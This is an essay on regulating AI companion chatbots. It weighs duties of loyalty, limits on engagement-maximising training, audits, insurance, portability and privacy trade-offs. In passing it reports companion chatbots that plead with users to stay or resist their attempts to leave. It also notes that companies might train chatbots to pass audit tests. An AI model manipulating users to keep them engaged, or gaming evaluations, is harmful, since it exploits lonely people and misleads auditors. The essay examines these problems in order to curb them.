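A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a duty of loyalty forbids it from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. Fraser and colleagues want companion makers to owe both duties, stated in open-ended terms because a list of specific risks will always miss some. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duty of loyalty to all AI assistants, so developers couldn't make design choices that put engagement, retention or revenue ahead of users' welfare. The law professor Gaia Bernstein has also suggested a duty of loyalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companions*.

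North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, sponsored by Senator Jim Burgin, would put such a duty into law for users of every age. According to *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids*, platforms would have to prevent emotional dependence and avoid collecting too much data. In *AI companions risk over-regulation with state legislation* (2025), the technology-policy think tank ITIF considers bills like this too sweeping. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they couldn't tell how much they might owe. They also note that Britain set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules.

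The objection is strong against a duty to prevent dependence, because a company can't guarantee that no lonely person will become attached, and the safest way to comply would be to turn lonely people away. It is much weaker against a duty not to exploit dependence. If a company's own tests showed that a feature kept people like Walter up later and left them unhappier, and the company retained it because it raised revenue, a court could use those documents to find the company disloyal. Proving that would still be expensive, and a duty that depended on what the chatbot said would face a First Amendment challenge.

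### Limits on time-maximising and romantic design

In January 2026, EPIC, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America published the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law that covers adults and every kind of chatbot. EPIC (2026) says the bill would restrict the use of personal data so that chatbots are less able to use manipulative companion-like features. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire, and also says that no single bill could solve every problem.

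A more direct rule would forbid companies from training or selecting models to increase the time people spend with them. Companies would lose revenue and a partly useful measure of quality, since people also spend more time with a good tutor. Enforcement would be hard, because training on users' ratings can have the same effect even if nobody measures time. But narrower versions have some support from sceptics. ITIF considers it much more reasonable to tackle reward systems that encourage extra time online than to impose a duty of loyalty.

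Some changes would be easy to make. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots that resist users' attempts to leave, recommends that they accept a user's decision to end the relationship. It also notes that loving partners don't end every turn with a follow-up question. A rule against automatic follow-up questions after a goodbye would have helped Dana on most nights.

Britain plans to keep under-18s away from chatbots built for sexual relationships, and a legislature could extend stricter rules to romantic companions for adults. The main objection is that romance isn't a reliable sign of danger, as Agarwal and colleagues' findings on coaches and guardians suggest. Judging by Replika's experience, a rule that suddenly removed romance would also hurt the people most attached to it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* suggests that the chatbot match the intimacy a user wants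 instead of always increasing it. Walter could then have a romantic companion without being pushed into one.

### Audits and insurance

Lange proposes independent review of updates that affect established relationships. An auditor could have tested Replika's 2023 update on volunteers and recommended notifying users before everyone received it. To assess ordinary use, auditors could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test of simulated goodbyes. Public ratings based on such tests would help buyers choose a chatbot, as crash-test ratings help them choose a car.

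The cost would be modest for a large company but could be heavy for a small one that updates its model every week. Companies might also train their chatbots to pass the test. Short simulated chats can't show what happens to Walter over two months, so auditors would need the company's long-term data as well. Fraser and colleagues warn that rules about process can turn into box-ticking.

Compulsory insurance would protect injured users when a company can't pay them. Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character Technologies now faces that risk, because the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance for AI developers, mainly for catastrophes. In the invented figures used earlier for the negligence formula, injuries cost 50 cents per user per year, so a premium that also covers the insurer's overheads might be 75 cents.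 An insurer would probably charge more for an app that pleads with users to stay, which would give the company a reason to remove the pleas.

The main objection to insurance is that nobody knows how often companion chatbots injure people, so insurers might refuse cover or charge so much that only the largest companies could stay in business. Insurance also pays only what the company legally owes, which would not include anything for Walter's lost evenings at the chess club.

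### Portability and help with leaving

Lange would require companies to give advance notice of updates that alter a companion's personality, provide a period in which users could opt out, help users when a service closes, and let them take their conversation history elsewhere. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly recommend giving users control over the companion's memory and technical and emotional support for leaving. Companies would have to keep old models running longer, which costs money and may mean keeping a model they believe is unsafe. A reasonable exception would let them act at once against a serious danger, if they still offered support afterwards.

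Portability protects users from being trapped by one company, but it doesn't necessarily reduce dependence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found users who moved a companion's "essence" between apps using old chats and personality descriptions. This preserved something that some of them valued, but for others it fed a cycle of restoration and loss. It would make sense to offer support with the export, and to let users choose a final goodbye instead.

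Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest companions with an ending planned from the start. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that attached users might object strongly. A planned ending would suit someone who wants three months of practice at conversation, but many users, including Walter, would choose an app without one.

### The privacy cost of protection

Most of these protections require a company to know more about its users. Character.AI planned to enforce its ban on minors using its own age-detection tool and an outside service, with face scans and government IDs as a last resort, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said the company hadn't explained how these checks would protect privacy.

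The danger is greatest when a real name is stored beside private conversations. Browning describes how a hacker stole a database of chats, many sexually explicit, from the companion app Muah.ai in 2024. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that identity photos of about 70,000 users might have been exposed through a contractor that handled age disputes. If one breach exposed both kinds of data, a blackmailer could link users' identities to their chats. It is safer for a separate service to check a user's identity document, send the app only a yes or no, and delete the rest of the data.

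Monitoring for dependence reaches further, because software has to examine everyone's conversations to find a few dependent users. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are dangerously attached, which is OpenAI's figure for the looser category of heightened attachment. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 19,970 wrongly, so about 94% of its flags would be wrong.

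That error rate may be tolerable if the company responds by switching off the chatbot's pleas to stay or suggesting a break, but it would not be if the company called the police or told a relative. The response should therefore be mild unless there is other evidence of danger. The company could also use times of use in place of some content scanning, since it does not need to read Walter's messages to see that he was online until three every night.

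Companies should not be allowed to use what they learn this way for advertising or for training a more engaging model. Otherwise, a law meant to protect lonely people would help companies target them. EPIC's bill would limit the use of chat logs for targeted advertising, a practice EPIC says Meta has already begun.
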